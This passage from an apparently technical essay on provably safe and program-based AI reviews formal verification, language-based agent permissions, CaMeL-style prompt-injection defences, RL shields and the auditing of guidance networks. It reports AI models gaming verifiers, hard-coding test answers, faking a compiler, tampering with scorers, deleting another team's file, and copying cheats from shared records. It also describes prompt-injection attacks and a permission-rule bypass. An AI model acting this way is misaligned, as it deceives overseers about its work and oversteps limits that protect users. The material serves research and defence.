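Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to formal models and not to the world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but a short circuit could still have stopped the computer, and the landing could still have failed. Dickson argues that models of anything as complicated as a human body or a society will be rough approximations, and that nobody can collect enough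 data about the starting conditions to make the models precise. At best, people might get guarantees about the approximations over short periods.

Both sides favour biology as an example. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably will not make dangerous DNA. Hatfield-Dodds said the model this requires would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

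Since Dickson wrote, AI has become able to prove security properties for more than a hundred software libraries. That progress addresses only part of the criticism. Dickson already expected AI to get better at proofs, but doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications before becoming dangerous itself.

Ammann accepts that every model is imperfect but argues that a model does not have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that could really happen. For example, a model might keep a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value, and a proof that covers every temperature below 50 also covers the real one. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation. It can be too wide to be useful, as can the bounds that verifiers compute for neural networks.

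Ammann suggests a test for DNA that does not require simulating a human body. A virus has to enter a cell to infect someone, so a computer could compare each protein that a DNA sequence encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let a virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which enter cells in the same way. The property being tested is much narrower than "harmless", since a sequence for a toxin might pass, but biologists could write it down and argue about it.

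Ammann also says the framework does not guarantee a failure rate of zero. A proof can establish an upper bound on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats. Such a bound is stronger than an estimate from past failures because it follows logically from the model, but it still fails if the model is wrong.

Guarantees that cover only a short time can be useful if the system has a safe way to stop. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system, with a simpler, more cautious one as backup. Software repeatedly checks whether the backup could still bring the system back to safety about two steps ahead. If not, the backup takes over immediately. This design suits a machine that can slow down or switch off, but not an AI that sends messages, because nobody can undo what a reader has learned.

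A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. The commenter also argued that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring pointless, but this objection is weak because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. The doubt about feasibility is harder to dismiss. Ammann cites passenger aviation and railways as areas where the approach already works, but engineers understand these far better than they understand epidemics or economies.

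Human psychology is an even harder case. Ammann says the framework is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, which led another commenter to ask how anyone could overapproximate it or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann proposes limiting what such an AI can communicate. If a verifier proves that an answer is correct and that no other answer is, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, so it can't hide a message in its choice of words.

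Program synthesis rarely meets this condition. "Sort, then double" and "double, then sort" are both correct, and larger tasks have vast numbers of correct programs. A stricter rule could require the shortest correct program, with ties broken alphabetically, but proving that no shorter program works could take far more computation than finding a correct one. Ammann suggests a looser alternative: limiting how much information the AI's choice can carry.

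Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes combining proofs with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. The trusted base then also includes the hardware's tamper resistance.

Dickson and Ammann disagree less about scope than their language suggests. Dickson doubts that anyone will prove that a chatbot never misinforms people, and Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. Ammann recommends it for securing software and for areas with solid science, such as power grids and supply chains. Dickson's objections are strong against a promise to prove that a general AI is safe, but much weaker against a proof that one component stays within stated limits.

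### Which properties people can specify

People can specify these properties today, because they concern only programs and their inputs and outputs:

- A program returns the largest number in any list.
- Decompressing a compressed file returns the original data.
- No input below a stated size can crash a library.
- A program translated into another language behaves like the original, which serves as the specification.
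- A computer rejects every login without the right credentials. (This says nothing about whether someone has stolen them.)

Other properties need a model of the world that experts could reasonably dispute. The list starts with the least contested:

- A controller keeps a power grid within safe limits. The physics is well understood, but the model must also predict demand and equipment failures.
- A self-driving car avoids collisions in a stated set of situations. The model must cover its sensors and the behaviour of other road users.
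- A DNA synthesizer refuses any sequence that could help a virus enter human cells. The model must predict how proteins interact.
- A plan to cool the planet stabilises the climate without damaging ecosystems. The model must predict how both respond to something nobody has tried.

Nobody can yet state these properties precisely enough to prove them:

- A chatbot never gives harmful advice.
- An AI system never lies, which would require a definition of what it believes.
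- An AI system never exploits human psychology.
- An AI system always follows instructions in the way people meant them.
- An AI system does what people want in every situation.

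## Limiting what a program can do through its language and permissions

A program that can only return a sorted list of numbers has almost no way to exploit human psychology, even though nobody can yet write a specification that forbids such exploitation. Limits of this kind apply to every program in a language, so nobody has to read each program or state everything it should do. They work best when a program needs few powers, and they get harder to design as it needs more.

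### Leaving operations out of the language

The simplest way to limit a program is to leave dangerous operations out of its language, as the four-operation list language does. This works only if the interpreter, the software that runs the programs, has no loophole that allows those operations, so the interpreter becomes part of the trusted base.

Forbidding the dangerous parts of a general language one by one is much harder. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) criticise permission rules that look for forbidden text in a command, because people can write the same command in many ways. In March 2026, for example, a bug in Anthropic's Claude Code let some forbidden commands through because the rules checked only the first command in a chain.

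A language can also guarantee that every program finishes. The list language does this by having no loops. A language with loops can do it too, if each loop must fix its number of passes before it starts and functions can't call themselves. But such a language can't express "keep searching until you find a solution" without a maximum number of steps, and program synthesis is this kind of search. A program that is guaranteed to finish can also take far too long. Ten nested loops of 1,000 passes each make 10<sup>30</sup> steps, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Practical systems therefore need a time limit as well.

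### Types that list a program's effects

In most programming languages, a type describes a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text. Some languages also use types to describe a program's effects, meaning anything it does besides computing a result, such as writing to a file. A type checker can then reject a program with a forbidden effect before it runs.

Zhou and colleagues built ELBA, in which a language model acts by writing programs in Haskell, a language of this kind. In one example, the model serves as a calculator, and its program must have the type `Int`, a whole number. If a user asks the model to delete every file on the server and then do a sum, a program that obeys has the type `IO Int`, because deleting files is an input/output operation, and the type checker rejects it.

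Most useful programs need some effects. In another example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Its programs can search DBLP, fetch an entry, or append an entry to a file. The append operation accepts only data of the type `Trusted Bib`, and only the fetch operation can create such data. The agent can sort and filter the entries but can't add made-up ones. It can still add a real paper unrelated to the topic.

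According to *LACUNA* (2026), ordinary types control the shape of an action but not its authority. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), Odersky, Zhao and colleagues control authority through capabilities, which are values that a program must hold to use a file, a network or another resource. In their version of the language Scala, a function's type lists every capability the function can use. A function may use less than its type allows but never more, according to *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026). Secret data arrives in a container that accepts only functions with an empty list. Such a function can summarise a secret report but can't send the report anywhere.

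Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project that contained passwords and other secrets. Two language models each went through 131 trials, most of which included planted instructions to reveal the secrets. Neither model leaked anything with the container, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The typed language had little effect on performance. Three models did slightly better with it on simulated customer service, and MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% of a set of software bugs, compared with 43.3% using ordinary tools.

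### How CaMeL tracks data

Type systems check a program before it runs. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks each piece of data while the program runs. They designed it to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Language models are vulnerable because they receive the user's instructions and the outside text as one stream and can't reliably tell them apart.

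CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a program, but never sees any outside text. The quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools, so it can only return a value to the program. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants to remind Bob about a meeting and says that Bob's address is in the last email. The planning model would write something like this:

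```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

The program is in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. When the program computes one value from another, the new value inherits the label. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy for that tool:

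| Line | What the interpreter records | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `message` comes from an outsider | Nothing, because reading email is always allowed |
| 2 | `address` comes from `message`, so it also comes from an outsider | Nothing, because the quarantined model has no tools |
| 3 | The email would go to an address that an outsider supplied | A trusted address, or the user's approval |

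An instruction hidden in the email can't add a fourth line, because the planning model wrote the program before the email was opened. But the hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's 2023 proposal divided the work between two models but didn't include the labels, and Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that this left the address unprotected. With the labels, the interpreter stops at line 3 and prompts the user.

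CaMeL resembles a small program-based AI, since it writes a new program for each request and that program determines which actions are possible. Nobody has to read the program, and its policies apply even if the planning model writes a bad program.

### The cost in completed tasks

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, some with planted attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in an early evaluation.

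In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with newer models and separated the effects of its two defences. With the two models kept apart but the policies switched off, CaMeL completed 67 to 71% of the tasks, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, none of 588 attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by nearly half, to 37.5%.

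The benchmark's attacks are too weak to show how much the policies help. Zhou and colleagues found that current models resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, even without policies. They then simulated a much stronger attacker by forcing the part of ELBA that read a planted instruction to obey it. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them.

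Other systems have similar drawbacks. FIDES, a Microsoft system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares its policy, using a system called FORGE, with a looser one that checks only where data came from. In this table, FORGE's baseline includes AgentDojo's built-in defence, and ELBA's figures come from the simulated strong attacks.

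| System | Tasks | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| FORGE with the looser policy | AgentDojo | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | AgentDojo | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| ELBA with Opus 4.7 | Slack, under attack | 71.2% | 47.8% |

Many tasks fail under these policies because the user wants outside text to affect what the agent does. Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. The agent can't choose its tools until it reads the list. Someone else may have written the items, and a policy strict enough to block an attacker's item would also block one from a coworker.

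### Later work on CaMeL

CaMeL's interpreter checks one action at a time, so it may detect a missing approval only halfway through a job. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it uses any tool. It turns the program into a finite state machine, and a model checker searches every path through the machine for policy violations. One policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If some path skips the approval, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the program. Checking every path is practical because CaMeL's Python excludes arbitrary `while` loops, which can repeat indefinitely. The checker assumes that the remaining loops can run any number of times, so it may reject a safe program.

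Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program changes a public value only if a secret bank balance is high. If the value stays the same, an observer learns that the balance is low, but CaMeL labels the value only when it changes. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s, and it is easy to miss in an unverified interpreter.

An alternative is LLMbda, a small language with an interpreter written in Lean. Its designers proved in Lean that secret data can't affect public outputs, whatever program a language model writes. The theorem does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. An agent written in LLMbda completed 65 to 75% of the banking tasks with its checks always on, about as many as CaMeL completed without policies.

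The agent did this partly by making exceptions. Its plan can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance, such as a bill the user has asked it to pay. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, and both exploited such an exception. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The labels can show that the payment details came from a file, but not whether the bill is genuine.

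CaMeL's guarantee also does not hold when several CaMeL agents work together, because one agent can pass outside text to another as if it were a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and none with the new channels. The agents completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes research on finding another way to finish a task when a policy blocks the original one.

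### Shields that replace unsafe actions

An interpreter like CaMeL's blocks a forbidden action or prompts the user. A moving machine may have no time to wait for an answer, so it needs a safe action to take instead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed a monitor, called a shield, for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

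A shield has to check more than the next step. For example, a car might be approaching a cliff with five free squares in front of it. At each step it can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. If it speeds up from 2 to 3, it will have two free squares left. Even with the hardest braking, it would next move two squares, then one, and go over the edge. The shield must therefore forbid speeding up, although the car would still be on solid ground after that move. Keeping a speed of 2 leaves three squares, which is enough to stop.

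Software can compute a shield by treating safety as a game against the environment. The software finds every state from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield then blocks any action that could take the system out of this set. The learner can be completely opaque, because the shield checks only its actions. But the guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is a sound overapproximation, like those Ammann proposes.

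Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several learning problems, and researchers have since extended the idea. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites versions for uncertain outcomes, multiple learners, partly hidden surroundings and unknown dynamics. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically builds the model and the shield for small grid worlds. Its developers compared learners with and without shields on a slippery path beside lava and in a game with a pursuer. In the pursuit game, the shielded learner did not have to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture, so it could focus on its task. Nobody has a comparable model of the much larger world in which a general AI would act.

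### Where the limits stop working

A more expressive language gives a weaker guarantee, because each new operation adds to what every program might do. This is a problem for a general AI. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who make agents secure by preventing them from "solving arbitrary tasks", but solving arbitrary tasks is roughly what makes an AI general. Giving each program only the powers its task needs partly solves this. In ELBA, an agent can call another agent with fewer permissions than its own, but never with more. Someone still has to decide which powers each task needs, and a program for running a company would need a lot of them.

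Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. An agent that may read a secret and send messages can leak the secret, which is why CaMeL tracks data between steps. But this tracking catches only the combinations that someone thought to forbid. For example, an agent that may trade shares and post on social media could buy shares and then post a false rumour that raises their price. A policy about secrets would not stop this, because no secret has moved.

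Some harm bypasses these checks. Odersky and colleagues' type system does not cover timing leaks, in which a program reveals a secret through how long it takes to run. It also can't control what an outside program does once the agent has started it. Requiring user approval can also fail, because users who see too many requests tend to approve them all, as CaMeL's designers acknowledge.

Calling a general neural model from a program brings back the model's opacity. In CaMeL, the quarantined model can't add a step, but its answers can determine which branch the program takes and what an email contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to operate ordinary software through the screen, and found that misleading content could make the perception model choose the wrong branch. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52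 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo, because the planning model had to prepare for screens it couldn't see. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models without these restrictions.

A program's permissions can still limit what an opaque neural model does. If the program calls the model through a function that has no effects and can return only "yes" or "no", the model can give the wrong answer but can't delete a file. The limit is much weaker if the model can return instructions that the program then carries out. Garby and colleagues saw a similar problem when a user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file. CaMeL wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so the file's author could choose the actions. With the policies off, two attacks succeeded this way. Someone checking that program would also have had to read the file to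 know what the program would do. If the instructions came from a neural model instead, there would be no file to read in advance.

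## Auditing the neural network that guides the search

Many different programs fit within the same permissions, and in most designs a neural network influences which of them the search finds. Nobody can read that network as code. How much this matters depends on how the system decides whether to accept a program.

### How a guidance network learns

DreamCoder's guidance network reads the examples for a task and estimates which library operations are likely to be useful. Half of its training uses tasks the system has already solved, and the other half uses invented tasks, which Ellis and colleagues call fantasies. To make a fantasy, the system assembles a random program from the library and runs it on inputs from the training tasks to produce new examples. It then searches for the best program for those examples and trains the network to predict it.

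This training deliberately biases the network toward some solutions over others that work equally well. If "sort, then double" and "double, then sort" both solve a task, the network learns to put all its probability on one of them, so the search doesn't waste time on both. These biases have lasting effects because the system builds its library from the solutions it finds. Ellis and colleagues found that the library grew deeper when a network guided the search.

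Language models can do the same job by writing whole programs, as GPT-4o did in Ryan Greenblatt's ARC-AGI system. They learn from huge amounts of text and code, and developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards them when their code passes tests. Because they write in general-purpose languages, they can propose a program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers. The four-operation list language can't express such a program.

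### Why an opaque network might do no harm

DreamCoder's network only ranks programs, and a separate check accepts or rejects them. If that check accepts only programs that do what the user wants on every input, it doesn't matter where a program came from, as with proof-carrying code. A faulty or even malicious network could waste time or stop the search from finding any solution, but it couldn't get a bad program accepted.

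A check might require a proof that a program doubles every number in any list and returns the results in ascending order. Every program that passes gives the same outputs as "sort, then double". The network could still lead the search to a program that is slow or hard to read, so a user who cares about speed or readability needs a check that covers them too.

The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on the check being complete. A check that uses only examples almost never is.

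### How many functions fit the examples

Consider a program that decides whether to unlock a door, based on five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the visitor has a badge and whether the fire alarm is ringing. There are 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, combinations of these facts. The program can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2<sup>32</sup> possible functions. Each new example settles one combination and halves the number that fit:

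| Distinct examples | Functions that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 10 | 4,194,304 |
| 20 | 4,096 |
| 30 | 4 |
| 32 | 1 |

The 20 examples leave twelve combinations uncovered, and 4,096 functions pass the check. For each uncovered combination, half of these functions unlock the door and half keep it locked, so the examples give no reason to prefer either answer. The choice depends on other influences on the search, such as a preference for short programs and the guidance network's ranking. A network trained mostly on programs that answer yes might steer the search to a function that unlocks the door in all twelve cases.

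Preferences also make program synthesis useful. A search that picked one of the 4,096 functions at random would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting all twelve cases right. Synthesizers often succeed with few examples because their preferences tend to match what people want. An auditor should therefore treat a network's preferences as an unwritten part of the specification rather than insist that it have none.

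The number of possible functions grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, and about 10<sup>302</sup> functions still fit after 20 of those combinations are given as examples. DreamCoder's list-processing tasks had 15 examples each, and the programs had to work on any list.

DreamCoder limits the network's influence, because its preference for short programs is an explicit rule that people can inspect. If the search had time to try every program up to a given length, the network would affect only the order in which it found them. But the search usually has a time limit, so the network also affects which programs it reaches.

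### Language models that exploit incomplete checks

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains. A proper answer would be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. That list passes a check on the example trains but is useless for any other train.

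To detect these shortcuts, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and tested each answer again. A rule about colour still works after the names change, but a list of names doesn't. Across all the models, they found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high, so more reasoning can make the problem worse.

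Helff and colleagues also trained two identical models with reinforcement learning, changing only the check that determined the reward. The model rewarded for passing the ordinary check increasingly took shortcuts, while the one whose answers also had to work after the renaming took almost none. This is good evidence that training with an incomplete check can cause a model to exploit it, although the experiment covered only one kind of puzzle.

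Hard-coded answers also appear in ordinary programming. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 programs written by a model trained on competitive programming. Sixty of them (8.6%) contained some form of cheating, and 56 of those included memorised answers to sample tests. Hidden tests rejected 59 of the 60, and the one that passed also contained a correct algorithm.

The search can choose a program that cheats over one that doesn't. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. Visible tests covered one feature at a time, and hidden tests combined the same features. On one task, an agent wrote a "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and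 43% of the hidden ones, but the search chose the fake one because it had the higher visible score. A search that preferred shorter programs would also have chosen the fake compiler, which had 2,900 lines, over the genuine one, which had 7,900.

Agents rarely cheated deliberately in Zhao and colleagues' study. More often, they wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers count any gap between the two scores as reward hacking, which normally means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Such a gap does show that the program is faulty, but an honest programmer who misunderstood how the features should interact could produce the same gap.

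In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures cheating more directly, as the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

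These are the rates for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
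| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios are ordinary agent tasks, so these rates may not apply to a model that proposes programs for a search. But even a low rate could matter in a search, which generates many programs and keeps those that pass a check. If 0.8% of the 2,048 programs that Greenblatt's system generated for each puzzle were cheats, there would be about 16 per puzzle. If the check were incomplete, the search could easily select one of them, especially if it found no genuine solution.

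This is most likely on hard problems. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that coding models rarely try to cheat on easy problems, and that more models tend to try it on harder ones. This fits the results on trains, and it is bad news for a program-based general AI, which would have to search for solutions to hard and unfamiliar problems.

It is less clear whether better models will cheat less. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the institute's researchers found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and suspected that training and alignment methods were the cause. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, but they may simply have been better at making the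 features work together.

### Neural parts inside the finished program

A neural network can also be part of the program the search produces. In Chollet's plan, for example, a perception module might turn a camera image into symbols such as "pedestrian", and ordinary code would then apply rules to those symbols. Researchers call such combinations neurosymbolic. People can read the rules, but even correct rules can give wrong results if the perception module produces the wrong symbols.

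Training the module would be easiest with images in which people had labelled every pedestrian and traffic light. Such labels are expensive, so developers often train it only on the program's final answers. The module can then learn the wrong concepts and still produce the right answers, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the car's perception module mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops every time. No amount of training data on when to stop will reveal the mistake, because both concepts lead to the same action.

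The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the module. An ambulance may drive through a red light in an emergency, so an ambulance using this module would also drive at pedestrians. The program's explanations would be wrong too, because it would report a red light when it had stopped for a person. Any proof that relied on the module's reports of pedestrians wouldn't cover real pedestrians.

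The same thing happens with sums of handwritten digits. Suppose the training data contains only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A module that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right even though it misreads every digit.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) measured this effect on a larger set of digits. The training data contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and the digits in each pair were either both even or both odd. A system could therefore confuse even digits with odd ones and still get every sum right. F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100, are high only if a system finds most instances of each item and makes few false reports. One system's F1 score was 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits, so testing only the sums would have made it look nearly perfect.

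A second experiment used a smaller set of digit pairs, and a third used real driving scenes. The driving system had to recognise 21 concepts, such as whether the road was clear, and choose among four actions.

| Task | What the training data included | Score on answers | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, 16 pairs | Sums | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Adding digits, smaller set | Sums | 99.5 | 0.0 |
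| Adding and multiplying digits, smaller set | Sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving | Correct actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | Correct actions and labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Learning two tasks together worked extremely well for digits. Many pairs of digits add up to 9, but only 4 and 5 also multiply to 20. Labelled concepts helped in the driving experiment too, but slightly lowered the score on actions. A developer who looks only at the final answers may therefore be tempted to leave the labels out.

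Training data that covers every possible case does not always prevent shortcuts. In another experiment, the system had to say whether the number of ones among three bits was odd, and the training data included all eight combinations. The system can answer correctly even if its module outputs 1, 0, 0 for every odd case and 0, 0, 0 for every even one. The researchers trained three kinds of system until they had 30 near-perfect runs of each, and all 90 runs had learned a shortcut. No run learned one when the researchers forced the module to handle each bit separately.

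*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy any rule of the form "if P, then Q" by always reporting that P is false. For example, a car that must brake whenever its module reports a pedestrian would never violate the rule if the module never reported one.

A mistake by the neural network can also go unnoticed if the program doesn't use the incorrect output. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system that answered questions about pictures of simple objects. It misjudged the size of an object but still gave the right answer, because the question didn't depend on that object.

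Marconato and colleagues note that reasoning shortcuts do no harm if people only want accurate answers in the conditions the system was trained for. But a general AI with a growing library would keep reusing its modules in new programs, where a wrong concept could lead to wrong answers. It might also learn the rules and the concepts at the same time. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* predicts that shortcuts will also affect such systems. These systems have more freedom to reach right answers through wrong concepts, because their rules can change to fit those concepts.

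An auditor can look for this problem before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and studies when a set of rules allows only the intended concepts. In the car's rule, "pedestrian" and "red light" are interchangeable, a clear sign that a shortcut is possible. The auditor can then ask for labels on those two concepts, or for a second task that treats them differently.

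If a developer can't remove the ambiguity, they can still make the module less confident about ambiguous concepts, as *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes. A module that confused pedestrians with red lights would then assign low confidence to both but high confidence to green lights, so people would know which concepts were safe to reuse.

### What an auditor can do

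The most useful step is to improve the check that programs must pass, because this helps no matter what is wrong with the network. Where possible, the check should require a proof that the program meets a good specification. Otherwise, hidden tests can catch many problems, as they did for *X-Coder*. The tests must be hidden from the search as well as from the model, because a search that keeps whichever program does best on them will start to select programs that exploit their gaps.

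Adding visible tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for the database but rose by 25 points for the compiler. Tests that change irrelevant details, such as the names of the trains, seem more promising because a program can't pass them by memorising those details.

Auditors can also test the guidance network itself. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to programming tasks, designed so that software can tell when a model uses one. This avoids relying on people or AI judges, who can both miss cheating. In one benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the cheating. But a good result on known loopholes doesn't rule out cheating through unknown ones.

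The auditor can also run the search with several guidance networks and compare the resulting programs. If the programs behave differently on an input that the examples don't cover, the auditor can ask the user which answer is right and add it to the check. In the door example, two functions chosen at random from the 4,096 would almost certainly disagree on at least one input, so if two networks trained on different data lead to the same function, that is some evidence that the choice is sensible. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the networks had similar training, because they may share the same bad preference.

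The networks also have to work separately, because networks that share a record may end up agreeing on the same cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 AI agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

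An auditor with only one network can still compare different programs for the same task. DreamCoder can keep several solutions to a task, and software can run them all on thousands of new inputs and report where their outputs differ. For restricted languages such as C-RASP, Jiang and colleagues' tool can sometimes prove that two programs give the same output on every input. Programs whose outputs match can still be wrong, since they may all contain the same mistake.

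The search should also keep a record of the programs it rejected. In the compiler case, the record would show that the search had found a genuine compiler and dropped it for a program with a higher score. An auditor who saw only the final program might conclude that the agent couldn't write a compiler. A large search can test too many programs for anyone to read the full record; one method that DreamCoder was compared with tested up to 400 million per task. But software could pick out the rejected programs that nearly passed, along with their scores and the network's rankings of them.

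The record can't include programs that the network never proposed. On small tasks, an auditor can repeat the search without the network, or with a different one, to check whether the network missed a better program. Vaid's results are also a reason to show the record to auditors but not to the networks, which might copy the rejected cheats.

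## Keeping a growing program library consistent

When a program passes its check, library learning can save parts of it for later programs to call. A bad choice by the guidance network can then affect many programs instead of one. The library also keeps changing, so an entry's earlier check may no longer apply.

### When a fragment is worth saving

DreamCoder treats library learning as compression. It saves a fragment when naming it shortens the whole collection of programs by more than the definition costs. For a collection P and a possible entry A:

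net saving = size of P − size of P rewritten with A − size of A

This example simplifies one from *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022). Each number, variable, operator and function name counts as one token. All three formulas add 3 to a product, so the possible entry is f(a, b) = 3 + a × b.

| Original formula | Tokens | Rewritten formula | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
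| 3 + (2 + 4) × 2 | 7 | f(2 + 4, 2) | 5 |
| 3 + 4 × (3 + x) | 7 | f(4, 3 + x) | 5 |
| 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)) | 9 | 2 × f(x, 2 + 1) | 7 |
| Total | 23 | | 17 |

The entry removes six tokens from the formulas, and its definition, 3 + a × b, adds five. This shortens the total by one token, so the system stores the entry. With only two of the formulas, the entry would remove four tokens and still add five, so the system would leave it out.

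### How DreamCoder and Stitch find fragments

Programs can share a structure without sharing any long stretch of code. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. Both go through the list and build a new one, but the first has x + x in the middle and the second has x − 1.

DreamCoder's abstraction step rewrites programs into equivalent forms to expose what they share. For example, suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. DreamCoder can rewrite the operation on each number x as "apply g to x", where g is doubling in the first program and subtracting 1 in the second. The code around g is then identical, so DreamCoder can save it as `map`, which applies any function to every item in a list.

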